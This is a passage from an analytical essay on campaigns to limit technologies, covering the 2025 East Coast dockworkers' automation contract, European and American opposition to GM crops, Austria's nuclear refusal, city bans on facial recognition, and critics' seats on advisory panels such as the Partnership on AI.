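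Talks on automation broke down in November. Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and declared his support for them. The two sides reached a deal about a week before the deadline, so the union got its automation terms by threatening a second strike, without holding one. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, according to Fortune.

The contract runs until September 30, 2030. It keeps the ban on fully automated terminals, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and rules out remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. An employer who wants other new technology must tell the union before buying it. The local union and the employer then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the matter. If the committee also fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. A terminal that breaks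 these rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work there.

The union's contract lets terminals keep their yard cranes and add more, but each new crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Before the full text was public, Labor Notes reported that employers would also add a job for each crane already in use, but the final contract leaves the staffing of those cranes unchanged.

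Arbitration also limits the union's power to refuse new equipment under this contract. The old clause, as Fortune quoted it, required the union's agreement for new equipment. The new one lets an employer go ahead after completing the procedure, even if the local union does not consent. In effect, the union can delay a machine, negotiate compensation for it and keep people working beside it, but it can block outright only the machines that the contract names.

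This is still more control than West Coast dockworkers have. Labor Notes reported that the country's only fully autonomous port cranes are on the West Coast, where the ILWU's agreement allows them. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, used a video to claim that automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated some 600 dockworkers' jobs. S&P Global reported that Maersk, the shipping company whose terminal he singled out, replied with figures showing that more longshore workers were getting paid there than before. Those figures include anyone paid for even one hour, so they don't show how much work there was.

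### Cranes bought by somebody else

The first serious test of the 2025 contract came within weeks. In April, ILA members in Norfolk, Virginia, found workers installing new semi-automated cranes, and the union alleged that it hadn't received the required notice. The terminal operator, Virginia International Terminals, which had signed the contract, replied that it couldn't comply because the state's port authority was buying and installing the cranes, according to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia, CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, and the authority had created the operator for that reason.

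The union sued the authority and its chief executive. According to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds and without prejudice, so the union can file it again. The court did not decide whether the authority may do what the operator had promised not to do.

The container depots of the 1960s had raised much the same problem. In both cases the union had a contract with one employer, and the work or equipment moved to an organization that hadn't signed it. The ILA complained that Virginia was resisting the new technology rules more than any other port from Maine to Texas, which suggests that other ports were complying better. But Virginia matters more than most ports because of its size. It had 116 of these cranes and planned to add 36, Labor Notes reported, citing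 the *Wall Street Journal*.

A small number of dockworkers can still stop a great deal of trade. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2% of the workforce there, were negotiating a new contract. Employers estimated that a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on November 21 (gCaptain, *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal*, 2026).

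The watchmen have leverage because of their position at the terminal gates, and musicians had it because a live performance was needed. Frame breakers had to create leverage by force, and the government could use force to take it away.

| Dispute | What workers withheld | Employers' fallback | Terms won | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Working machines, by breaking them | New machines under army protection | Better rates from some hosiers | A short time |
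| Swing riots, 1830 | Threshing machines and public order | Cheap hand labor, then the army | Promises of higher wages; machines put away | Wage promises had no enforcement; machines possibly scarcer for decades |
| Recording bans, 1942–44 and 1948 | New recordings | Stockpiles, old records, singers without bands | Royalties to pay for free concerts | Union-run fund until 1947; its successor still operates |
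| West Coast docks, 1960 and 1966 | Consent to changes in work rules | The highest dock costs in the country | $27.5 million, then $34.5 million; a wage guarantee | Guarantee until 1966; peace until 1971 |
| New York docks, 1960–69 | Labor, and consent to smaller gangs | A court order suspending the strike for 80 days | A container royalty; a guaranteed annual income | Guarantee raised in 1969; royalty still paid at the 1960 rate |
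| East and Gulf Coast docks, 2024–25 | Labor at ports handling over half of US ocean imports | Few other ports, and no federal intervention | 62% more pay; no full automation; an operator for each new yard crane at busy times | Until September 2030, with the rules already in dispute in Virginia |

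## Public campaigns against genetically modified food, nuclear power and facial recognition

Dockworkers and musicians could stop something by refusing to work. Most people who object to a technology can't, because nobody needs their work to run it. A shopper who distrusts engineered maize, a family near a planned reactor or a pedestrian passing a facial recognition camera can refuse only as a customer, a voter or a litigant.

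### Supermarkets and modified soya

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in the laboratory, most often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. British shoppers initially accepted GM food. The chemical company Zeneca sold tomato paste in cans that advertised the genetic alteration, and the paste outsold every competitor through the summer of 1996 (Mohorčich, 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*).

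Opposition to genetically modified food began when American exporters mixed Monsanto's weedkiller-resistant soya with the ordinary crop, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. Monsanto's British spokeswoman told campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not", according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*. Wallace (2017), of the campaign group GeneWatch, writes that campaigners took direct action against shipments, stuck their own labels on supermarket products and handed out leaflets outside stores.

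In March 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and the other big chains followed. Tesco, the largest, held out until 1999. The Independent reported that more than 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize, and that the company worked with Greenpeace to remove them. Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* reported that one in four shoppers in a Tesco survey had wanted GM products off the shelves. A Tesco director said customers saw no new benefits in them.

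One in four is a minority, and an even smaller share of Marks & Spencer customers had asked for a ban. But The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* reports that fewer still wanted GM food. This made the campaign much easier than most boycotts. When a boycott divides people by party, the company's supporters may buy more and offset the lost sales, but shoppers had little reason to leave Tesco for going back to ordinary soya.

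The structure of the food industry also helped the European movement, and *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman 2004) identifies it as a main reason for the movement's success. According to Mohorčich, mergers had left a few powerful supermarket chains that competed hard on perceived quality and bought from processors who could get non-GM supplies elsewhere. The supermarkets could therefore do without Monsanto and the other seed companies, which needed them as buyers, so campaigners only had to persuade the supermarkets. Consumers were also nervous after the British government's 1996 announcement about mad cow disease, which campaigners had done nothing to bring about.

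In *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns* (Walker, 2019), the founder of the supermarket chain Iceland claims the credit for keeping British food almost entirely free of GM ingredients. He also admits to one large compromise. Iceland and most of its rivals allowed farmers to feed animals on GM crops, because keeping GM and non-GM feed apart had become too expensive. Shoppers who avoided GM soya in ready meals were therefore often buying meat from animals raised on it.

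### The moratorium and the labels

Governments moved partly because campaigners understood the approval procedure. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the European Union needed the consent of the member states, which could object or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already wary. Mohorčich writes that Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave their officials scientific papers and introduced them to sympathetic scientists, and that by 1998 requests for more data had halted the approval system. Public opposition also rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, though only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands.

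The EU approved no GM product between October 1998 and May 2003, according to the American Society of International Law's analysis, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. No law required the halt. A World Trade Organization panel later attributed it to the conduct of five member states, the European Commission or both, according to a summary of the ruling on InforMEA, a United Nations treaty portal. The EU denied before the panel that any moratorium existed.

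Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision to withhold approvals until Europe had stricter rules. If so, the governments were refusing only until their conditions were met, even though many of the campaigners behind the moratorium wanted no GM crops at all. In 2003 the EU required companies to trace and label GM food and feed (European Parliament, 2003), and approvals resumed in 2004.

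Under these rules a food needs a label if accidental or unavoidable GM traces make up more than 0.9% of it, but meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM crops need none, according to *Labelling and traceability*, a guide from BVL, Germany's food safety office. Most food manufacturers in Spain removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, Guerrero (2025) reports in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, prepared for the US Department of Agriculture. The labelling rule had nearly the effect of a ban because manufacturers had already learned from supermarkets that the label would reduce their sales.

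The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the WTO and won in 2006. The panel found undue delays in 24 of 27 product approvals and ruled that the national bans it examined lacked proper risk assessments, according to the US trade office's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The campaigners still kept most of what they had gained. By the time of the ruling, the EU had restarted approvals but kept its labels. Washington asked for permission to retaliate in 2008, then agreed to suspend the arbitration, and the trade office still lists the dispute as pending.

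A 2015 EU directive let governments openly refuse to allow an approved GM crop to be grown in their territory on grounds other than the EU's own environmental risk assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. Agence Europe's *Nineteen countries aim to ban EU-authorised GMOs* (2015) reported that 19 of the 28 member states gave notice that they would do this for some or all of their land. None of the five countries then growing GM maize was among them, so the opt-outs did not change what was grown, AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015) noted. The directive mainly let governments block future crops, and Monsanto had already said in 2013 that it would stop seeking approval to grow new ones in Europe, according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013).

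### What American campaigners obtained

Schurman and Munro (2009) conclude in *Targeting capital* that British campaigners effectively closed their country's market to GM food in the late 1990s, while American campaigners had a negligible impact. They explain the difference largely by how the two food industries were organized. American supermarkets had less power over processors than British ones did, and American farmers had adopted GM crops extremely fast. By 2006 almost 90% of the American soy crop was genetically engineered.

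"Negligible" slightly understates the influence of American campaigns. They helped shelve a GM potato and a weedkiller-resistant wheat and delay a growth hormone for dairy cows, according to Mohorčich, and in 1999 Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz switched away from GM ingredients. These were mostly products that people eat directly, sold under brand names that a campaign could damage. Companies kept using GM crops to make corn syrup and soybean oil.

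American groups got regulators to set conditions on use. The Environmental Protection Agency required farmers who grew insecticide-producing maize to plant a refuge of ordinary maize on part of their land, so that insects would develop resistance more slowly. In 2000 a coalition of campaigners found traces of a maize approved only for animals in taco shells, which led to large recalls. Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, after Vermont had enacted its own labelling law. Since 2022 companies have had to disclose GM ingredients, but they can do so with a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and ingredients with up to 5% unintended GM material are exempt.

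American campaigners therefore influenced some of the terms on which GM crops were used, while European campaigners largely decided where, by keeping the crops out of most of the continent's fields and off its shelves. Neither group determined whether the world would use the technology, and farmers planted a record 216.0 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Spain and Portugal, the only EU countries that still grow GM crops, have about one in every 3,000 of those hectares. Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares, according to Guerrero, and Portugal planted 575, according to DGAV (2026), the Portuguese food and veterinary authority.

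### What Europe gave up, and the new rules on gene editing

The EU's small area of genetically modified crops has roughly halved since 2016, when it was 136,338 hectares across four countries, according to Inf'OGM's *Europe*. Spanish planting reached its lowest point in 2023 and has since stabilized, Guerrero reports. Lack of water and competition from other crops explain part of the fall. But MON810, the only variety the EU allows farmers to plant, is also now obsolete. Guerrero reports that companies and public researchers have little interest in developing replacements they might never be allowed to sell. Campaigners who wanted the technology gone would count this as a success.

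Farmers elsewhere benefited from adopting GM crops. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and reduced pesticide use by 37%, with larger yield gains in developing countries. European farmers would probably have gained less, because many already controlled pests well. American exporters lost about $300 million a year to the moratorium, according to their own industry's estimate, quoted in CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. *From Streets to Suites* finds that protest in Germany also weakened the managers who championed biotechnology inside pharmaceutical firms, and that some firms shifted investment away from domestic projects.

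Some of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. Poor countries that exported food to Europe worried about losing customers there if they planted GM crops, Mohorčich writes. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia turned away American food aid because it contained GM maize. Its government cited health as well as trade, so European campaigners were not solely responsible. This deterrent has also weakened. Developing countries had 57% of the world's GM crop area in 2024, according to *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) from ISAAA, an organization that promotes the crops.

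In 2007, *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* argued that European campaigners had deflected the Commission only "for a time" and that changing world markets would make it harder to keep doing so. The EU's treatment of gene editing partly supports this. Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, or insert a gene from a plant it could have crossed with. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old GM rules covered such plants, but on June 17, 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for them. According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the old rules hold until it applies on July 17, 2028.

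The regulation creates two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and it exempts them from most GM law. Food from these plants will carry no label, but seed bags must have one so that farmers can avoid the plants, according to Crop GE Regulations' *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops* (2026). Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still require risk assessment and labels, and governments can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

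Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the EU's regulation on these techniques the most radical change to EU law on GM organisms in three decades. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports that opponents said the vote had failed farmers, consumers and breeders. But opponents kept some important restrictions. Crops with genes from unrelated species, the target of the 1990s campaigns, stay under the old rules. European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) also lists plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide as excluded from category 1. Those two traits made GM crops a commercial success elsewhere.

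### Austria votes against its reactor

On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against switching on their first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The no side won 50.47% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some opposition supporters a reason to vote no regardless of their views on nuclear power. He stayed in office and won the next year's election with a larger majority.

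Austria's refusal of nuclear power is one of the most complete and longest-lasting refusals of any technology. The referendum result was narrow and partly accidental, and could easily have been reversed, but that December parliament passed a law forbidding nuclear power generation without another referendum. Supporters of the plant tried for years to reopen the question, until the 1986 Chernobyl disaster ended their chances. In 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution.

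Austria's unused nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, which its owners kept in working order until 1985, is usually estimated to have cost about 14 billion schillings in total, or roughly €1 billion. Austria still needed the electricity, so utilities built a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr, partly to use the power lines meant for the reactor. The station burned coal until 2019, and Austria still imports electricity from neighbours that run reactors.

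Movements in other countries had to work without a decisive vote. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, compares how open the political systems of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany were to new demands, and how capable their governments were of carrying out their chosen policies. Swedish and American opponents found many openings in the political system, so they mostly lobbied, sued and campaigned for votes, while French and West German opponents found few and more often held mass demonstrations and occupied sites.

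France's government was closed to opponents and able to carry out its plans, and it went on building reactors. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could use courts and divided authorities to delay construction, which made it more expensive even where they never changed official policy. Sweden's government responded most directly. After a 1980 referendum, parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. Only two reactors, both at one site, had closed under that policy by then, and that year parliament voted to let companies replace the remaining ones.

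Kitschelt's explanation probably gives institutions too much credit. Electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, so many American utilities had their own reasons to cancel reactor orders. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb examined 18 countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion, conflict among elites and the viability of the movement's goals also mattered. Kolb also found that which political openings helped a movement depended on its demands, which could range from stopping one reactor to ending a national programme.

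Several economists have estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out, which ended in April 2023, cost billions of euros a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and the extra air pollution killed people.

### Whether Austria kept a say over Temelín

Austria's experience with its neighbours is a good test of the warning that those who refuse a technology lose influence over it. Temelín, a Czech nuclear plant about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border, combined a Soviet reactor design with Western control systems, which worried Austrian engineers as well as campaigners. Austrian protesters blocked border crossings in the autumn of 2000, as the first reactor neared start-up.

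The Czech Republic started the reactor anyway. But it was applying to join the European Union, and every member, including Austria, had to agree. In December 2000 the two governments met at Melk, in Austria, with the EU's enlargement commissioner as mediator. The Czechs accepted an environmental review, a hotline for reporting incidents and safety talks between experts. A further agreement in November 2001 listed problems to resolve, such as the protection of high-pressure steam pipes and the risk of earthquakes, and Austria let the energy part of the accession talks close in return. Two months later, more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition calling for a veto unless the plant shut. The Austrian government kept to the agreement, and the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004.

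After that Austria had little left to bargain with. Its politicians complained for years that the Czechs had not fully resolved the safety problems, but Temelín kept running. The province of Upper Austria sued the plant's owner in an Austrian court. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austrian courts could not order a plant with a valid Czech permit to stop if they treated Austria's own licensed factories more leniently.

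Austria has since fought other countries' reactors mainly through EU rules on state aid. It lost its case against British support for the Hinkley Point C plant in 2020, when the court held that each member state may choose nuclear power for itself. In September 2025 it won an important case against Hungary's support for the Paks II plant. The court ruled for Austria because the Commission had approved the aid without checking whether Hungary had broken procurement rules in awarding the contract to a Russian company, an issue unrelated to nuclear safety.

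Austria decided against having reactors of its own and got modest terms from the Czechs for about three years. Refusing nuclear power doesn't seem to have reduced its influence over them, which came from its vote on Czech accession to the EU. It would have had that vote with or without reactors. A country that ran its own plants might have had more technical authority in the expert talks, but its voters would probably not have cared enough to block a border.

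### City bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing pictures of their faces with a database. In 2015 privacy groups walked out of federal talks on a voluntary code for the technology. Police in the United States had used it for years with little public discussion when, in 2018, researchers showed that some commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

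City councils were a promising target because they control police budgets and a few hundred determined residents can influence them. About twenty local governments followed San Francisco in limiting facial recognition, and a few states did too. These limits have had very different outcomes.

| Limit | Year adopted | What it covered | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | All city departments | In force in 2025 |
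| California | 2019 | Police body cameras | Expired in January 2023 |
| Boston | 2020 | City officials, including police | In force in 2025 |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | City departments and businesses open to the public | In force in 2025 |
| Vermont | 2020 | Police across the state | Exception for child sexual exploitation added in 2021 |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Police | Council allowed searches for violent crimes in 2022 |
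| Virginia | 2021 | Local police, unless the legislature approved | Replaced in 2022 by rules allowing use |

New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again as violent crime rose and the department asked for it back, but required officers to report each use. According to a Politico analysis, police ran 15 searches in about the first year, which led to one arrest. If those figures are typical, the city had lost very little by going without the technology, although a larger department with more cameras might benefit more. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans officers had also been getting live alerts from a private camera network, which the council's rules did not allow.

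Police elsewhere found simpler ways around the bans. The Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked agencies outside the city at least five times to run searches for them. A city can control little beyond its own officers' use of the technology. Its laws don't bind federal agencies, and in 2025 immigration agents began scanning people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

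Negotiation can win limits on a technology already in use, as it did in Detroit. In January 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture from a shop camera. He sued, and the 2024 settlement bars Detroit's officers from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or from going straight from such a result to a photo line-up. Detroit's police still use the software. A ban gives a city's residents more protection from their own police, but the settlement's terms also cover searches that will happen anyway.

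### Companies that stopped selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from the police market for facial recognition within a week. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

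Civil liberties groups had been pressing Amazon for two years by then, so they can claim some of the credit. But Congress passed no national law, and Clearview AI, a small company that had collected billions of photographs from websites, kept selling to police and grew. It had less of a public reputation to protect than Amazon, and its whole business depended on customers like the police. After the most reputable sellers left, the companies still in the market were those least sensitive to criticism.

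IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, and the planned functions included facial matching. IBM said this was consistent with its policy because the system wasn't for mass surveillance.

### The Illinois law

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and people in the state worried about who would buy the prints. Almost nobody noticed the law when it passed, but it had more effect on companies than any of these campaigns. A private company must get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and may not sell the data. Anyone whose data a company takes unlawfully can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose.

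The timing was close to ideal in Collingridge's terms, because people could already imagine the harm and hardly any companies yet had a business to defend. In 2015 users sued Facebook over software that suggested names for faces in photographs, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. Facebook shut the feature down later that year and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people, most of them outside Illinois. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, and surely considered the settlement too.

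Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022. It agreed never to sell access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States, and to keep the database from Illinois's state and local police until 2027. The restriction on police went further than Illinois's biometric privacy act, which does not cover government agencies.

Private lawsuits made the difference. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and no attorney general sued a large technology company under it until 2022. That case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company. A determined attorney general can therefore win a large settlement, but residents have to wait for one who will sue.

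Success also brought pressure to weaken the Illinois law. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company broke the law each time it scanned someone without consent, and the fast-food chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion for fingerprint scans at work. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment from a company for repeated scans, but it kept the consent rule.

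Illinois's biometric privacy law doesn't ban facial recognition products, but it requires companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces, and some companies chose not to offer their products there. Sony wouldn't sell residents its robot dog, which recognizes its owners' faces, and Google excluded them when it offered an app that matched selfies to museum portraits. Employers also paid large sums over fingerprint time clocks that had caused no obvious injury, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to higher wages or lower prices.

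## Seats on panels and whether they change decisions

Few campaigns end with a law as strong as the one in Illinois. More often, a government agency or a group of companies sets up a panel on the technology and invites critics to join. The critics then have to guess whether they would change the panel's decisions or only lend them credibility, an outcome called co-optation.

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams across much of the American South, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The agency let established farming interests shape its agricultural program because it needed their support, but the local associations it set up in the name of democratic participation mostly helped to carry out decisions made elsewhere. If Selznick was right, panel members have influence roughly in proportion to how much the convener needs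 them.

### AIDS activists and the trial committees

In 1988 Americans with AIDS had one approved drug that attacked the virus, AZT. Two federal agencies largely controlled which treatments would follow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which drugs companies could sell, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for a national network of clinical trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) is the standard account of how patients gained influence over both agencies.

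On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested more than 170 of them. Many belonged to ACT UP, a direct-action group founded in New York the year before. Within two weeks the FDA issued rules to speed up the approval of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. The protest wasn't the only cause, because a White House task force on cutting regulation had asked for faster approval that summer. The activists also had allies among conservatives who wanted a weaker FDA.

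In May 1990 about 1,000 people protested at the NIH, demanding a say in which drugs researchers tested and how. Researchers had already begun admitting activists to some meetings. Soon patients' representatives were regular voting members of the trial network's committees.

The NIH had a practical reason to share power, because it couldn't run trials without volunteers. In the original AZT trial, some participants had their capsules analyzed to find out whether they were getting a placebo. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get some of the drug. People who disliked a trial's rules could break them secretly, drop out or never enroll. In the bargaining formula, the researchers' fallback was half-empty trials with unreliable results, so activists who could tell them what patients would accept had something valuable to offer.

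The activists objected to placebos where a treatment already existed, and to rules that barred participants from taking other medicines, including drugs that prevented a deadly pneumonia. They also wanted trials to admit more women and drug users, and people whose laboratory results fell outside narrow limits. Some government statisticians had similar doubts, and in 1990 a group of them and their colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for broader entry rules and more flexible designs.

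ACT UP members also proposed a scheme called the parallel track, which let people who couldn't join a trial get an experimental drug from their doctors while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, endorsed the idea in June 1989, and that autumn the manufacturer of the drug ddI began supplying it to patients on these terms.

Epstein attributes the activists' credibility to several things they did at once. They learned the language of medicine, with help from members such as Iris Long, a chemist. They established themselves as representatives of patients, combined ethical arguments with scientific ones, and took sides in existing disputes among researchers. He also notes that many of the leading activists were well-educated, middle-class white men, who could get a hearing more easily than most patients could have.

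The committees could change a trial's design but not a drug's price. The maker of AZT cut the drug's price by 20% in September 1989, a few days after activists chained themselves to a balcony at the New York Stock Exchange.

Success also divided the movement. In 1991 some members of ACT UP's New York chapter, many of them women, proposed a six-month ban on meeting government officials. They thought officials were rewarding a few insiders with access while neglecting women with AIDS. Early in 1992 a number of the chapter's treatment experts left to form the invitation-only Treatment Action Group. Epstein saw a general problem, that some activists had grown distant from the people they represented by becoming experts, and those people now had to take their word much as they had once taken their doctors'.

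Both sides later won something. In January 1993, after protests and a lawsuit, the government widened its definition of AIDS to include invasive cervical cancer and several other conditions, a change women activists had long demanded. The same year, Congress gave an NIH office control over the AIDS research budget, broadly as the Treatment Action Group had proposed.

Each side also made mistakes, or at least changed its mind. Some ACT UP members had tried to stop a trial of AZT in pregnant women, partly because they thought it treated the women as a means of protecting their babies. In 1994 the trial found that AZT cut transmission from mother to child by about two-thirds. Activists who had pressed for quick approvals also began to worry that nobody knew whether the approved drugs kept people alive. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to insist on larger trials before approving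 a new drug, saquinavir, while other activists wanted it released quickly. Seats on panels gave patients real influence over the trials, but activists still had to work out which trials to push for.

### A nanotechnology framework written with DuPont

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a meter, where familiar substances can behave in new ways. In 2005, when the United States had almost no rules specific to nanotechnology, the heads of the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) jointly called in the *Wall Street Journal* for its careful development. Their organizations then set out to write a procedure companies could use to assess the risks.

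DuPont owned one of the world's largest seed companies and had watched Europe turn against GM food, so it had reason to want an environmental group's support for how it handled the next new technology. But it did not need Environmental Defense's agreement to make or sell anything.

The two organizations published a draft in February 2007 and the final *Nano Risk Framework* that June. In its six steps, a company describes the material and its life cycle, evaluates the risks, chooses precautions, records the decision and reviews it later. Where data are missing, the company should assume a reasonable worst case until it has better information.

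In April 2007, between the two versions, a coalition of unions and civil groups, including the United Steelworkers, Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, published an open letter rejecting the scheme. They argued that a voluntary scheme written by one company and one campaign group would delay binding rules, and that the workers and members of the public most exposed to the materials had no part in it. That summer they published their own principles, which called for mandatory regulation.

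DuPont did apply the framework to its own products. It assessed tiny iron particles that can clean up polluted groundwater and decided not to use them at its sites until scientists knew more about what the particles turned into. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report based on the framework, but such reports are guidance that companies can ignore.

The results of a federal program soon supported the coalition's doubts about voluntary schemes. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer information about their nanoscale materials. About 30 did, and the agency estimated that roughly 90% of the materials likely to be on sale went unreported. It did not adopt a mandatory reporting rule until 2017, and that rule required a one-time report rather than proof of safety.

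The coalition was therefore right about voluntary reporting, but its refusal didn't bring binding rules any sooner. Environmental Defense also wanted regulation, and it kept asking for it despite working with DuPont. Neither approach had much public pressure behind it. Surveys at the time found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and the consumer revolt that DuPont had reason to fear never came.

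### Sixteen months of talks on facial recognition

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. The advocates joined working groups and offered proposals for 16 months, according to the joint statement they issued when they left, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

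In the facial recognition talks, the advocates wanted companies to get people's permission before identifying them, with some exceptions. When the companies refused, the advocates offered a narrower rule, as Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law's privacy center recounted in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. The companies rejected that too, and would not even agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name.

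This was a strange point to be stuck on, because Illinois law already required companies to get consent. But a code that conceded the principle might have strengthened the case for similar laws elsewhere. If the talks collapsed, the companies could continue as before in most of the country, since a Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass a privacy law. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) likewise wrote on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that companies had "no incentive" to agree to anything that might constrain their business.

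In June 2015, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. Nine people signed the withdrawal statement, eight for their organizations and Bedoya for himself. The NTIA said it was disappointed and would continue with whoever wanted to stay. Bedoya thought a "multistakeholder" process without consumer groups was no longer "multi", but the agency had no rule requiring those groups to agree.

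The remaining participants finished the code a year later. In a response published in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), Bedoya and seven consumer and privacy groups complained that it merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" questions such as whether enrollment should be voluntary and whether anyone might use the data to judge a person's eligibility for a job or a loan. It did not encourage them to ask for consent. Under the code, companies should let people control the sharing of their face data, but only when the data would go to unaffiliated firms that didn't already have it.

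The NTIA's previous talks, on privacy notices in mobile apps, suggest that the groups could have done little to improve the code by staying. The Consumer Federation of America took part in those talks for more than a year, then opposed the resulting code because it thought the notices might mislead people about how widely companies shared their information.

Leaving kept the groups' names off the facial recognition code and gave them an example to use in arguing for legislation, but they have not won a federal law. Two organizations whose staff signed the statement, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, later supported city bans on facial recognition, which were legally binding. The first of those bans came four years after the walkout, so the walkout probably had little to do with them.

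### Access Now joins and leaves the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat (2020). That majority could not make a member company change a product, because the partnership had no power to do so.

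The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in 2019, hoping to contribute human rights research and press for ways to hold companies accountable. It already had a representative on the European Union's expert group on AI and had helped write that group's ethics guidelines. On joining the partnership, it warned that ethical principles could be only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

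Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that no document the partnership produced could match that position.

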